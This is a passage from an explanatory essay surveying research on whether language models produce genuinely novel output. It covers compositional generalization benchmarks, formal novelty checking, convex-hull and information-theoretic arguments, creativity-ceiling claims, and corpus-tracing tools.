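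Later work supports the warning. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and found that replacing the words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models, but not of models without pretraining. Peng, Uselis and colleagues found a similar problem in models that match images with captions (*CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*). On artificial data, accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the test pairings had occurred in training.

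However, exposure cannot explain all the effects of pretraining. Orhan found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also improved on these English benchmarks. Code and foreign web pages contain some English, but probably not enough to account for the whole gain. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the scores worse. Pretraining on language and code seems to teach something about combining parts that carries over to new material, as well as supplying particular combinations, but COGS scores alone can't distinguish these two effects.

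### Boden's three kinds of creativity as mathematics problems

COGS covers new fillers, new arrangements and greater depth, but not new rules or concepts. Boden also divides creativity into three kinds by what it does to an existing way of thinking. In Franceschelli and Musolesi's summary, combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within the current style of thinking, and transformational creativity changes that style. They argued in 2023 that models trained to follow their training data could reach the first two at most.

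*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into mathematics tests. Programs fill in about 40 problem templates, in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic puzzles, and compute the answers. Each template calls for a particular method, so the researchers can control which methods a model practices before the test. The paper uses "compositional" and "transformative" for Boden's "combinational" and "transformational".

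| Kind | Practice problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count certain rectangles inside an octagon | Do the same for a twelve-sided figure |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that use letters from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that use letters from n − 1 each of a, b and c |

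The word-counting problems show what Sun and colleagues mean by a transformative test. The practice problem can be solved by cases, adding 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one to get 130. For a general n, the list of cases grows without limit. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ n-letter words over three letters and subtract the three that use only one letter, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

Another test problem is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 after practice with polynomials that have rational roots. The practiced method is to list the possible rational roots and try each one, but none of them works. Substituting x = t − 2/t reduces the equation to t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. This is a quadratic equation in t⁵ (the benchmark's hint gives t², apparently by mistake), with solutions 8 and −4. Taking t⁵ = 8 gives x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196.

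Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 practice problems for each setting. On the exploratory tests, the model often improved on problems harder than any it had practiced. In one family of logic puzzles, which it initially solved 30% of the time, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practiced difficulty levels and by 53 points at higher ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points.

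Combining skills went less well. After practice, the model often scored above 69% on each skill separately, but its scores on problems that needed both usually rose by a few points at most. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points. On the transformative tests, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the researchers read the model's work and found that it had used the familiar method on the easiest cases. In another setting, practice with the familiar method lowered the model's score from 70% to 40%.

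A model that knows a rule can still fail on a deeper problem because it carries out too few of the steps. Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, and all of them fell from near-perfect scores on simple problems to nearly zero on complex ones. On one kind of matrix problem, they examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning when its answer was wrong. Calculation made up about 65% of the text at the lowest level of difficulty and less than 40% at the highest, with guesses accounting for much of the difference. The calculations it did carry out became more reliable at the higher levels.

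The tests also match Boden's categories only loosely. OMEGA's exploratory problems are mostly larger versions of old ones, which is closer to greater depth than to finding unexpected possibilities within a style. Its transformative problems require a method absent from the practice set, but mathematicians have long known the method of counting everything and subtracting the exceptions, and any model trained on much of the web has probably read about it. OMEGA therefore has another form of the hedgehog problem, because it withheld the method only from the last stage of training. A model that solved every transformative problem might be recalling the right trick. A failure is more informative, because it shows that the model did not find the method even if it had read about it.

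Newer scores are higher, though most reports do not separate the three kinds. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives overall OMEGA scores of 53.4% for Olmo 3.1 Think and 47.7% for Qwen 3, each with 32 billion parameters. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) examines 100 transformative problems, using models with about 7 billion parameters. The base model could already solve 42 of them, and no version of the model could solve 34, so only about 24 were useful for testing whether reinforcement learning made any difference. A single percentage for transformative problems therefore combines many that need no change of method with others far out of the model's reach.

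*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model solved 45.4% of held-out OMEGA problems within 64 attempts when its earlier training examples showed varied solution strategies, and 39.4% when they showed similar ones. Before testing, both versions were also trained on other problems from the same supposedly out-of-distribution set, so the result supports using varied training examples but doesn't show that the model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

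A better case for a new rule comes from a related set of programming puzzles. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) based the puzzles on *Manufactoria*, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by colored tape. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for the solutions, so no solution in that language could have been in the pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle.

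Ordinary reinforcement learning could not help, because a model that never succeeds never receives a reward. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps of the second stage, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and it eventually solved all 100 test puzzles.

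The model had learned a procedure that it apparently could not carry out before, and it is hard to describe that as retrieving a stored answer. But the test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles, and people had designed the partial credit that got the learning started. The puzzles also resemble finite automata, abstract machines covered in computer science textbooks. Models trained this way still did poorly on the benchmark's transformative tests, such as one with a bouncing ball whose path repeats exactly. They could learn a new rule when a grader rewarded steps toward it, but they rarely changed approach unprompted.

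### Automating the judgment for theorems

In OMEGA, the researchers know which method each problem calls for because they wrote the templates. Nobody has that information for a new theorem. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) tries to judge novelty automatically with a program called AViD. It was motivated partly by the First Proof project's finding that models had solved some problems by adapting published proofs without credit. AViD has a language model translate the theorems in a mathematics article into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It then runs up to three checks.

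AViD first marks a theorem as trivial if any of six automatic proof methods in Lean can prove it within a short time limit. This removes statements such as 2 + 2 = 4, which a search might otherwise report as new because nobody had published them. Next, AViD looks for earlier versions of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and in two indexes that together hold about 17 million statements from papers and books. A language model then judges whether the closest earlier statements are equivalent to the theorem.

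If the theorem is already in Mathlib, its proof may still be new, so the last check compares the two proofs. AViD lists the premises of each, meaning the lemmas, theorems and definitions that the proof uses, and leaves out basic machinery that nearly all proofs share. It then calculates the Jaccard distance:

d(A, B) = 1 − (premises used in both proofs) ÷ (premises used in at least one)

For example, Porto compared two proofs that the square root of 2 is irrational. One argues from divisibility by primes, and the other counts how many times 2 divides each side of an equation. Together they use 18 premises, 5 of which appear in both, so the distance between them is 1 − 5/18, or 0.72. AViD treats proofs as different if the distance is above 0.5. Porto chose that threshold as a design value and tried it on only five pairs.

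One pair exposed a problem with the measure. Euclid and Euler gave well-known and quite different proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but both Lean versions cited the same library theorem, which already states this result. After filtering, the two proofs had only two premises between them and shared one, for a distance of 0.5. Porto concludes that the measure compares "formalizations, not ideas".

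Porto never used the distance step on real papers. The tests on real papers translated only the statements of theorems, so there were no formal proofs to compare. They used papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because someone else had already proved the result. In a close study of five withdrawn papers and five others, the translation succeeded for seven, including four of the withdrawn ones. AViD did not find the earlier result for any of those four. It matched one of the other papers to earlier work, but the translation had left out half of that paper's theorem.

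Porto identifies three obstacles that would affect other systems too. One is that a translation can pass Lean's checks and still misstate the original. In one case, the language model defined "congruent number" so that every number qualified. Lean checks that statements are consistent with their definitions, but it can't check whether those definitions match what the original author meant. Porto read the seven successful translations and found that only the four from withdrawn papers were faithful. Porto had chosen the translating model partly for its success on those papers, which may have made the results look better than they should.

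The indexes were a bigger limitation, because no comparison method can find a source they don't contain. Twelve of the withdrawal notices in the wider collection named the earlier work, and neither index contained any of those works. Most of them dated from before 1991, when arXiv began. People who unknowingly reprove a theorem are often repeating a classical result, the kind of work the indexes cover worst.

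The remaining obstacle is that other researchers cannot rebuild the test set unless somebody kept copies, because arXiv deletes a paper's source files when the author withdraws it.

Even with a complete index, AViD would cover only part of structural novelty. It assesses theorems one at a time, so it would miss an article that contributes a combination of known results. Porto also acknowledges that AViD cannot recognize a new definition that changes how people see a problem, so we could not use it to find out whether the proofs found with AI in 2026 needed new concepts.

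### Whose parts?

Each of these methods starts from a choice of parts, whether rules of grammar, problem templates or premises in Mathlib. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that any judgment of similarity depends mostly on this kind of choice. Any two things share some properties and differ in others, so calling them alike means little until someone specifies in what respect.

Take the phone sonnet, the bicycle sonnet, a recipe and a tax form. Suppose that every possible group of these four texts corresponds to a property that exactly the members of the group have. There are 16 groups, including the empty one. The two sonnets are together in four of them, and so is every other pair, including the phone sonnet and the tax form. So if all properties count equally, any two things are equally similar. The physicist Satosi Watanabe called this the ugly duckling theorem, because it makes an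 ugly duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Changing what counts as a part can also change which kind of novelty an item has. If "hedgehog" is a part in COGS, then "The baby liked the hedgehog" is a new combination of known parts. If the parts are "hedgehog as subject" and "hedgehog as object", the same sentence contains a part that the training set lacks, so it no longer tests combination. Similarly, the substitution x = t − 2/t is a new method if algebra is described by its methods, but a combination of known operations if it is described by subtraction, division and other single steps. If the parts are as small as letters, every book is a combination of known parts.

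People who say that models merely recombine what they have read need to specify what counts as a part. The claim is true of every author if the parts are small enough, but it may be false of models if the parts are larger. People who credit a model with a new idea likewise need to specify what counts as the same idea, since almost any output is new under a strict enough definition.

Researchers face this choice even when they agree on the formula. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) uses the divergence measure of Keysers and colleagues, but takes its compounds only from the formal queries that a model has to produce, not from the questions' wording. The same split between training and test data could therefore score differently under the two versions.

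The best reply to Goodman is that only some vocabularies of parts predict what a learner will find difficult. Keysers and colleagues found that, across their splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in the networks' accuracy. The relative lengths of training and test examples, another reasonable way to describe what is new about a test, accounted for only 11% to 22%. This difference would be hard to explain if all descriptions were equally good. The rules that generated the questions evidently capture something about how these networks learn.

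But a vocabulary that works for one learner may not work for another. In the grammar of COGS, "hedgehog", "bahufowu" and a new vocabulary entry are all nouns, so swapping one for another should make no difference. Yet T5's accuracy ranged from 83% to 6% depending on which was used. To predict T5's errors, we also need to know how often it has seen each word and in what contexts. The parts that matter to a model may also differ from those that matter to a human reader, who would find nothing original in "hedgehog" moving from subject to object.

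The reply also works best where people already know the rules. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Google's plain-language account of the method, van Zee (2020) states that the researchers assume they understand how the examples were generated. They do understand this for their own questions, because they wrote the 443 rules that produced them. Nobody has written down the rules that produce sonnets, so a critic who says that the phone sonnet is only the bicycle sonnet with different nouns has decided by taste what counts as a part. That choice may be good, but to support it as Keysers and colleagues supported theirs, the critic would have to show that it predicts something, such as which poems readers find stale.

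## New relative to the training distribution: can a text predictor go beyond its data?

Instead of breaking the phone sonnet into parts, a critic can say that it isn't new because it falls within the model's training distribution. Many people make the stronger claim that a text predictor can never produce anything outside that distribution. Researchers call such items out-of-distribution, but they use the term in different senses, and an item can be outside the distribution in one sense and well inside it in another.

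### Four meanings of "outside"

"New" can mean that an item is absent from the training corpus, or that the training distribution gives it a very low probability. It can also mean that the item lies outside the distribution's support, which is the set of all items with probability above zero, or outside the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull applies once each item is described by a list of numbers, which makes it a point in space. If the training items are pins in a board, their convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

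Even in two dimensions, a point can be new in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the training distribution produces only points in a ring, between 1 and 2 units from the center. All directions are equally likely, but 99.9% of the points land more than 1.5 units out, spread evenly over that part of the ring. The corpus is eight points spaced evenly around the ring, each 1.8 units from the center. The rubber band around them forms an octagon whose sides come within 1.66 units of the center.

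| Distance of a new point from the center | Absent from the corpus | Improbable | Outside the support | Outside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 1.2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1.99 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The point at 1.99 units is outside the hull, though it is as ordinary as any in the corpus. The center lies midway between opposite pins, so it is inside the hull even though it can never occur under this distribution. Averaging two valid items can produce an invalid one. For example, the number halfway between two working telephone numbers may be unassigned.

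For text, the support is hard to determine. A language model normally gives every string some probability, however small, so no string is outside the model's support. To find the support of the training distribution, we would have to know which texts people could never have written.

Theorists avoid this problem by defining the language themselves. In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026), a generator succeeds if its string is in the support of the distribution but not in the sample. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) describes a similar game in which an adversary reveals examples from an unknown language and the generator must eventually produce only valid strings that are new. Suppose the adversary has revealed 4, 8 and 16, and the language must be the even numbers, the multiples of four or the powers of two. The generator can answer 32 without knowing which language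 it is, because 32 is new and belongs to all three.

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) points out that requiring strict novelty in this game limits how much of the language the generator can cover. If the generator may never repeat a revealed string, the adversary can "steal" strings by revealing them first.

### Do models only interpolate?

To interpolate is to estimate a value between known ones, such as the temperature at one o'clock from readings at noon and two. To extrapolate is to estimate a value beyond the known range, such as next week's temperature. People often argue that we can't trust a language model to produce anything really new, because trained models are reliable only when they interpolate, and anything really new requires them to extrapolate.

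In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) place a task beyond a model's "novelty horizon" if it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training support, causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or information from after the training data ends. As a test, they had a language model write programs to generate readings from a short-circuited circuit with diodes. The model worked first from basic specifications and then from the full experimental procedure, and they compared both sets of readings with real measurements.

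The generated data were far too consistent. Real instruments make small errors, so the measured voltage, current and resistance disagreed slightly, typically by about 0.006 ohms. In the generated data the discrepancy was about a hundred trillion times smaller, which suggests that the programs had calculated one quantity from the others. Even with the full procedure, all the generated voltages were below 0.3 volts, outside the range in which the diodes change how the circuit behaves.

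This is weak evidence about the hull. The experiment met all three of the researchers' conditions at once, so we can't tell which one caused the failure. The comparison also had no human control. A physicist who had to invent readings for a circuit she had never measured might get the noise wrong too.

A more basic problem is that, when it takes many numbers to describe each item, nearly everything is outside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of N earlier points if N is above the following threshold, and almost certainly outside it if N is below:

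2^(d/2) ÷ d

For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points, and for 200 it is about 6 × 10²⁷. (The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

This is because a point has more ways to be extreme when there are more dimensions. If we measure only the heights of 1,000 people, the last person has a 2 in 1,000 chance of falling outside the range of the others, by being the tallest or the shortest. If we describe each person by hundreds of numbers, a person can also have the highest or lowest value of any weighted combination of those numbers, and almost everyone does for at least one combination.

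Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They used a standard image-recognition network, which represents each image by 512 numbers, and randomly selected some of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Such networks still recognize new photographs well, so being outside the hull can't be enough to make a model fail.

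New images would still tend to fall outside the hull even if images varied in only a few underlying ways. Balestriero and colleagues also generated points along a single winding curve, where one number is enough to specify each point. When the curve wound through many dimensions, new points still tended to fall outside the hull. The same can happen on a circle, where each point lies outside the hull of all the others, however many there are. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used a similar two-dimensional picture to argue that models must extrapolate even on new data of a familiar kind.

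The results about hulls refute the claim that models only interpolate if interpolating means staying inside the hull of the training data, because models often succeed outside it. But a defender of the claim can reply that she meant staying close to the data in some other sense. A new photograph of a cat may be outside the hull and still be very like other photographs of cats. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which also reports that every test image was outside the hull, calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". The results do not rule out that models only interpolate in the defender's sense.

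The defender then needs a way to measure closeness before she knows whether the model has succeeded. Otherwise she can call every success interpolation and every failure extrapolation, and no result could count against her claim. Balestriero and colleagues themselves hope for better geometrical definitions of interpolation and extrapolation. Compound divergence is one measure that can be calculated in advance, but it works only where researchers know the rules that generated the data.

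The second premise is doubtful too, because something new can lie between familiar things. A recall notice written as a love sonnet, for example, falls between two familiar kinds of text.

### Does training penalize novelty?

Another argument, based on the training objective, is that the better the training works, the less likely the model should be to write anything new. Pretraining raises the probability of the texts in the corpus. Since probabilities add up to 1, it has to lower the probability of other texts, including any that are new relative to the corpus.

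This is correct in the limit of a perfect fit. Suppose that a corpus consists of four different poems and that the model can represent any probability distribution over whole poems. The lowest possible average loss is −log ¼, or about 1.39, and the model reaches it only by giving each of the four poems a probability of ¼ and everything else zero, which means it can only recite its corpus.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, show what happens when a model cannot fit its training data perfectly. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. During training, the network sees real images with noise added and learns which direction leads back to the originals. A network that learned this perfectly from a finite set of images would estimate, at each step, how likely the noisy picture was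 to have come from each training image, and would move the picture toward each one in proportion to that likelihood. As the picture gets closer to one image, that image becomes a more likely source, so the next step moves the picture closer still. The process always ends in an exact copy of a training image.

Real diffusion models often produce pictures far from anything in their training sets, so their originality must come from failing to fully meet their training objective. Convolutional networks, a common type of image network, fall short because they update each pixel using only a small patch around it and apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best that a learner could do under these two restrictions. Such a learner produces a mosaic of patches from different training images.

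In the simplest example, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white, and each patch is three pixels by three. A perfect learner could produce only those two images, but the restricted learner can produce any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority color of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide qualify because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the middle one, while stripes one pixel wide don't because only three match.

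Kamb and Ganguli then set the patch sizes in their formula to suit each trained network and gave the formula and the network the same starting noise. On four image collections, the formula predicted the pictures from the best-matched networks with a median r² of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. It even reproduced trousers with three legs. These can appear because each patch is less than about five pixels wide late in the process, so each part of the picture takes shape without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

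The critics' description of models as stitching fragments together fits these networks very well, even though the networks produce pictures that were not in the training set. But these are small image models, and the theory does not cover attention, which language models use to relate distant words. When Kamb and Ganguli tried their formula on an image network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77.

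To predict text it has not seen, a language model has to give probability to strings that are not in its corpus. A model that fit its corpus perfectly and could only recite it would fail on almost any new document, because nearly all the 20-grams in such a document are new and the loss on a text with a probability of zero is infinite.

The corpus also contains ideas that were new when someone first wrote them down, such as jokes and theorems. To predict such a text before seeing it, a model would have to give some probability to the new idea. Training a model to predict text therefore penalizes what people are unlikely to write, but not novelty itself.

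Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that predicting a text can take more work than writing it. They quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on murder mysteries. A model that predicts the murderer's name just before the book reveals it must have worked out the answer from the clues, whereas the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and then planted the clues.

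The researchers tested the idea on artificial data. A program generated sequences of eight symbols, using a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. They showed a model the sequences but hid part of the table, so to predict well it had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far. It learned to do this, although the program that generated the sequences never estimated probabilities. Estimating probabilities from counts is an established statistical method, but it was new relative to the process that produced the training data.

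A model may still produce new ideas too rarely to be useful. If it gives a new proof a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, nobody will ever see that proof by sampling. The argument from training loss is a reason to expect less novelty, especially at low temperatures, but it does not show that novelty is impossible.

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion. It grants that agents built on language models already produce valuable, novel and surprising results, but says they cannot transform an existing way of thinking, because the underlying model is still a probabilistic model of human language. This doesn't follow, since people have transformed their ways of thinking many times and described the results in language. The paper also calls testing for this kind of creativity an open and possibly unsolvable problem, which makes its claim hard to check.

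### Can processing data add information?

Information theory seems to offer a more rigorous argument. Let W be something we want to know about, X the training data and Y the model's output. The mutual information I(X; W) measures how much knowing X reduces our uncertainty about W. If Y depends on W only through X, the data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

No processing can make the output more informative about W than the data were, even if it uses random numbers. For example, if W is the result of a coin toss and X is a photograph too blurred to show it, no software can recover the result by sharpening the photograph. The argument against novelty runs as follows:

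1. A model's output is processed training data.
2. Processing data adds no information.
3. Whatever adds no information is not new.

The first premise is true only of a model working alone. A model that searches the web, asks its user a question or receives the results of an experiment has another source of information about W. For a model without such sources, the inequality correctly rules out some kinds of new output. For example, it can't know who won an election held after its training data ends, although it may guess.

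The third premise is the weakest, because in this sense a theorem adds no information to its axioms. In 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but nobody knew its factors until Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903. They are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding them was a discovery even though they add zero bits to the number, which determines them completely.

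There is a similar rule for single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. A short program could in principle list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, so by this measure the complete list contains hardly more than the axioms do.

Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power and so would see every consequence of the axioms at once. People and models have to work those consequences out. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. By classical measures, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because the rules of chess and the learning procedure are both short. Yet the trained network takes up megabytes and plays better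 than any person.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. To show that computation can create such structure, they trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Each cell is on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. Under rule 15, the pattern repeats in a simple way, and the model soon had nothing left to learn. Under rule 30, the result was effectively random, and the model made no progress. Under rule 54, the model kept improving with more training because the rule produces complicated but partly predictable patterns. The three rules are about equally short, so a deterministic calculation can yield a lot to learn or almost nothing, depending on the rule.

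Search can also produce new results. Random numbers let a model make many different attempts at proving a theorem, and a proof checker can then pick out one that works. The random numbers contain no information about the theorem. The proof already followed from the axioms, and the search supplied the computation needed to find it. Developers can also train the model on its successful attempts, as they do in reinforcement learning for mathematics.

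*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that more searching explores a given type of candidate more thoroughly but does not create new types. For example, a system trained on records of people computing would not necessarily single out computation itself as something to define and study. The paper reports no known case in which scaled-up search alone produced a new basic concept, but it calls its claim "a bet that could lose". The data-processing inequality does not help settle the question, because it applies equally to mathematicians working from axioms.

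### Is there a ceiling at 0.25?

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, has calculated a maximum for the creativity of language models. The university (2025) announced that their creativity is "capped at the level of an average human" and that a model will never produce anything both truly original and effective. Dolan (2025) explains the calculation in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost.

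Cropley defines creativity as effectiveness multiplied by novelty. He takes the model's probability for the next token, p, as a measure of effectiveness, since likely words fit their context. He treats novelty as the inverse, 1 − p. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is effective but not novel, whereas "growling cloud" is novel but makes no sense. The creativity score is therefore

C = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

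A square is never negative, so C can't exceed ¼, and it reaches ¼ only when p is ½. Tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.09. Cropley then places the maximum on a scale of human creativity, at the boundary between everyday amateur work and professional work.

The algebra is correct, but it isn't specific to language models. Given the opening of a line, a poet is also more likely to choose some next words than others. If we scored her by p(1 − p), she could not exceed 0.25 either. Cropley avoids this conclusion by allowing human work to be both highly effective and highly novel, which in effect scores people by a different rule.

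Probability is also a poor measure of effectiveness. Suppose twenty words would each complete a sentence perfectly, and the model divides the probability evenly among them. Each word then has a probability of 0.05, so the formula gives it an effectiveness of only 0.05.

The biggest problem is the step from a single token to a whole work. Token probabilities multiply, so the result depends on whether we apply the formula to each token or to the complete text. For two texts of 100 tokens, the scores are as follows:

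| Probability of each token | Score of each token | Score of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.99 | about 0.01 | about 0.23 |

The text whose tokens all reach the maximum scores almost zero as a whole, because its total probability is tiny, while the text whose tokens are nearly all predictable scores close to the maximum. Neither score measures how good the text is. Good writing can consist of common words, like the *New Yorker* line about the estranged couple, and a long proof can reach an unexpected conclusion by steps that each follow naturally from the last.

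Novelty and usefulness do trade off, but more loosely than the formula assumes. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49 between the rated originality and usefulness of language models' answers to a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. The perfect inverse relation that Cropley assumes would be −1. Originality therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in usefulness. *Creative Priming* (2026) avoids the assumption by scoring whole responses, with separate scores for their quality and for how much they differ from a set of other responses.

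Dolan mentions that Cropley's analysis simplifies the relation between novelty and effectiveness and assumes basic methods of choosing tokens. Cropley also cites studies in which machine-written stories and solutions ranked in the 40th to 50th percentile of human work. Those results are evidence about the models tested, but they don't support a permanent ceiling, since a model could rank there for many other reasons.

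### Experiments where researchers know all the relevant data

Some researchers have tested novelty directly by inventing tasks for which they know every training example and every valid answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models one such task on the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke works because "sneakers" connects "shoes" and "spies", which otherwise have little to do with each other. The experiment uses abstract symbols in place of words. Each "parent" symbol has several "children", and a valid string names two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. The model sees some of these strings in training and then has to produce others.

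There were three more tasks. In one, the model had to find triangles in a network of linked symbols. In the other two, it had to write scrambled lists of links that could be rearranged into a circle or a line. Nagarajan and colleagues scored each model by

algorithmic creativity = (different outputs that are valid and absent from the training set) ÷ (all outputs)

Suppose a model produces 100 strings, of which 10 are invalid and 40 are copies of training examples. If the remaining 50 include 30 different strings, the score is 0.3.

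Ordinary next-token training did rather badly. Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, scored nearly five times as high on the two discovery tasks when it was trained to predict all the tokens of a string at once. A text diffusion model also beat a next-token model of similar size, by up to five times. In almost all settings, scores were low mainly because models copied training examples, not because their strings were invalid.

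Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to the order of the tokens. The easiest way to compose a valid string is to choose the parent first and then two of its children, just as a joke writer starts from the punchline. But a next-token model learns to predict the parent after seeing both children, when the answer is obvious, so it gets little practice at planning ahead. Instead it learns which children go together. This takes far more data than learning which parent each child belongs to, because 100 parents with 50 children each form 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings but only 5,000 links between parents and children.

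Next-token models still produced some strings that were valid and new, so the training objective doesn't rule this out. Nagarajan and colleagues also attached a meaningless random string to the start of each training example, and gave the model a fresh random string each time it generated. The outputs became varied and often new, even when the model always chose the most likely token. This is hard to reconcile with Cropley's argument, because every token was as predictable as possible. The researchers say they do not understand why the random strings work.

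All the valid strings in these tasks are within the support of the training distribution by design, so the tasks test only whether a model can produce valid items that are absent from its corpus, which doesn't require a new rule. Nagarajan and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, which today's strongest models use heavily. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) later used the tasks to study steering models as they generate, and found that steering one way could reduce copying and raise novelty, while the other could make more outputs valid. In *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), Aditi Raghunathan, who worked on the original experiments, proposes this kind of creativity as a test for visual models.

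Chess is a different test because ratings show whether a model plays better than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes small models trained to predict the next move in written records of online games, without being shown a board or the rules. One learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, and another from games by players rated up to 1300. At a sampling temperature near zero, both played at about a 1500 level. A player rated 1500 normally scores about 95% against one rated 1000.

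The improvement comes from averaging out mistakes. Suppose three players each find the best move in a certain position half the time, and each has a different favorite blunder. A model that imitates all three gives the best move a probability of ½ and each blunder ⅙. At a temperature of 1, it does no better than the players. Near zero, it always chooses the best move, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in every position, the model needs a low temperature to beat the best player.

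Voting helps only when people make different mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, probably because those players chose less varied moves. The experiment shows that an imitator can do better than the people it imitates, but it provides little evidence of originality. The winning vote goes to a move that many players already make, so a low temperature made the models better than the players they learned from by making their play more conventional. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that they found denoising of errors and not novel solutions.

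Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extend the idea to combining knowledge. They trained GPT-2 on short texts, generated by simulated experts, about a network of fictional people and places. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, but different experts made different mistakes. After training on texts from 100 experts, the model got over 80% of the facts right, again by a kind of vote among the experts.

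A vote can't answer a question that no expert has any information about. So Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that combine two facts, where no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know a woman's employer, while only another knows where that employer was born. These questions are outside the support of the training data, since no expert could have written the answer. The model can still answer if it has learned a general way to chain facts, which may be simpler than memorizing every combined answer. Abreu and colleagues report that their experiments confirmed the conditions they had proposed for this kind of success. Like the made-up words in the COGS experiments, the fictional names ensure that pretraining did not supply the answers.

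## How to establish what a model has already seen

Researchers can be sure what a model has seen when they test it with fictional names and invented symbols, but most of the outputs people argue about are in ordinary language. To find out whether a model took the phone sonnet's lover from the bicycle poem, somebody has to search its training data or, if the data isn't available, use indirect evidence. The easier methods can show that a model probably saw something, but it is much harder to show that it didn't.

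### Searching the corpus and tracing influence

The most direct way to establish what a model has seen is to search its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this while a user chats with an OLMo model. The tool finds the stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the model's 3.2 billion training documents. It keeps those least likely to match by chance, up to about one for every twenty tokens of the answer, and displays documents that contain them. This takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

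In one demonstration, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien with the line "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found a piece of Hobbit fan fiction with the same words. In another, the model solved a competition problem, and its calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared verbatim in the training data. The Tolkien line may well be borrowed, but the calculation is harder to interpret, because the answer is always 210 and a model that worked it out itself could write the same line. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output.

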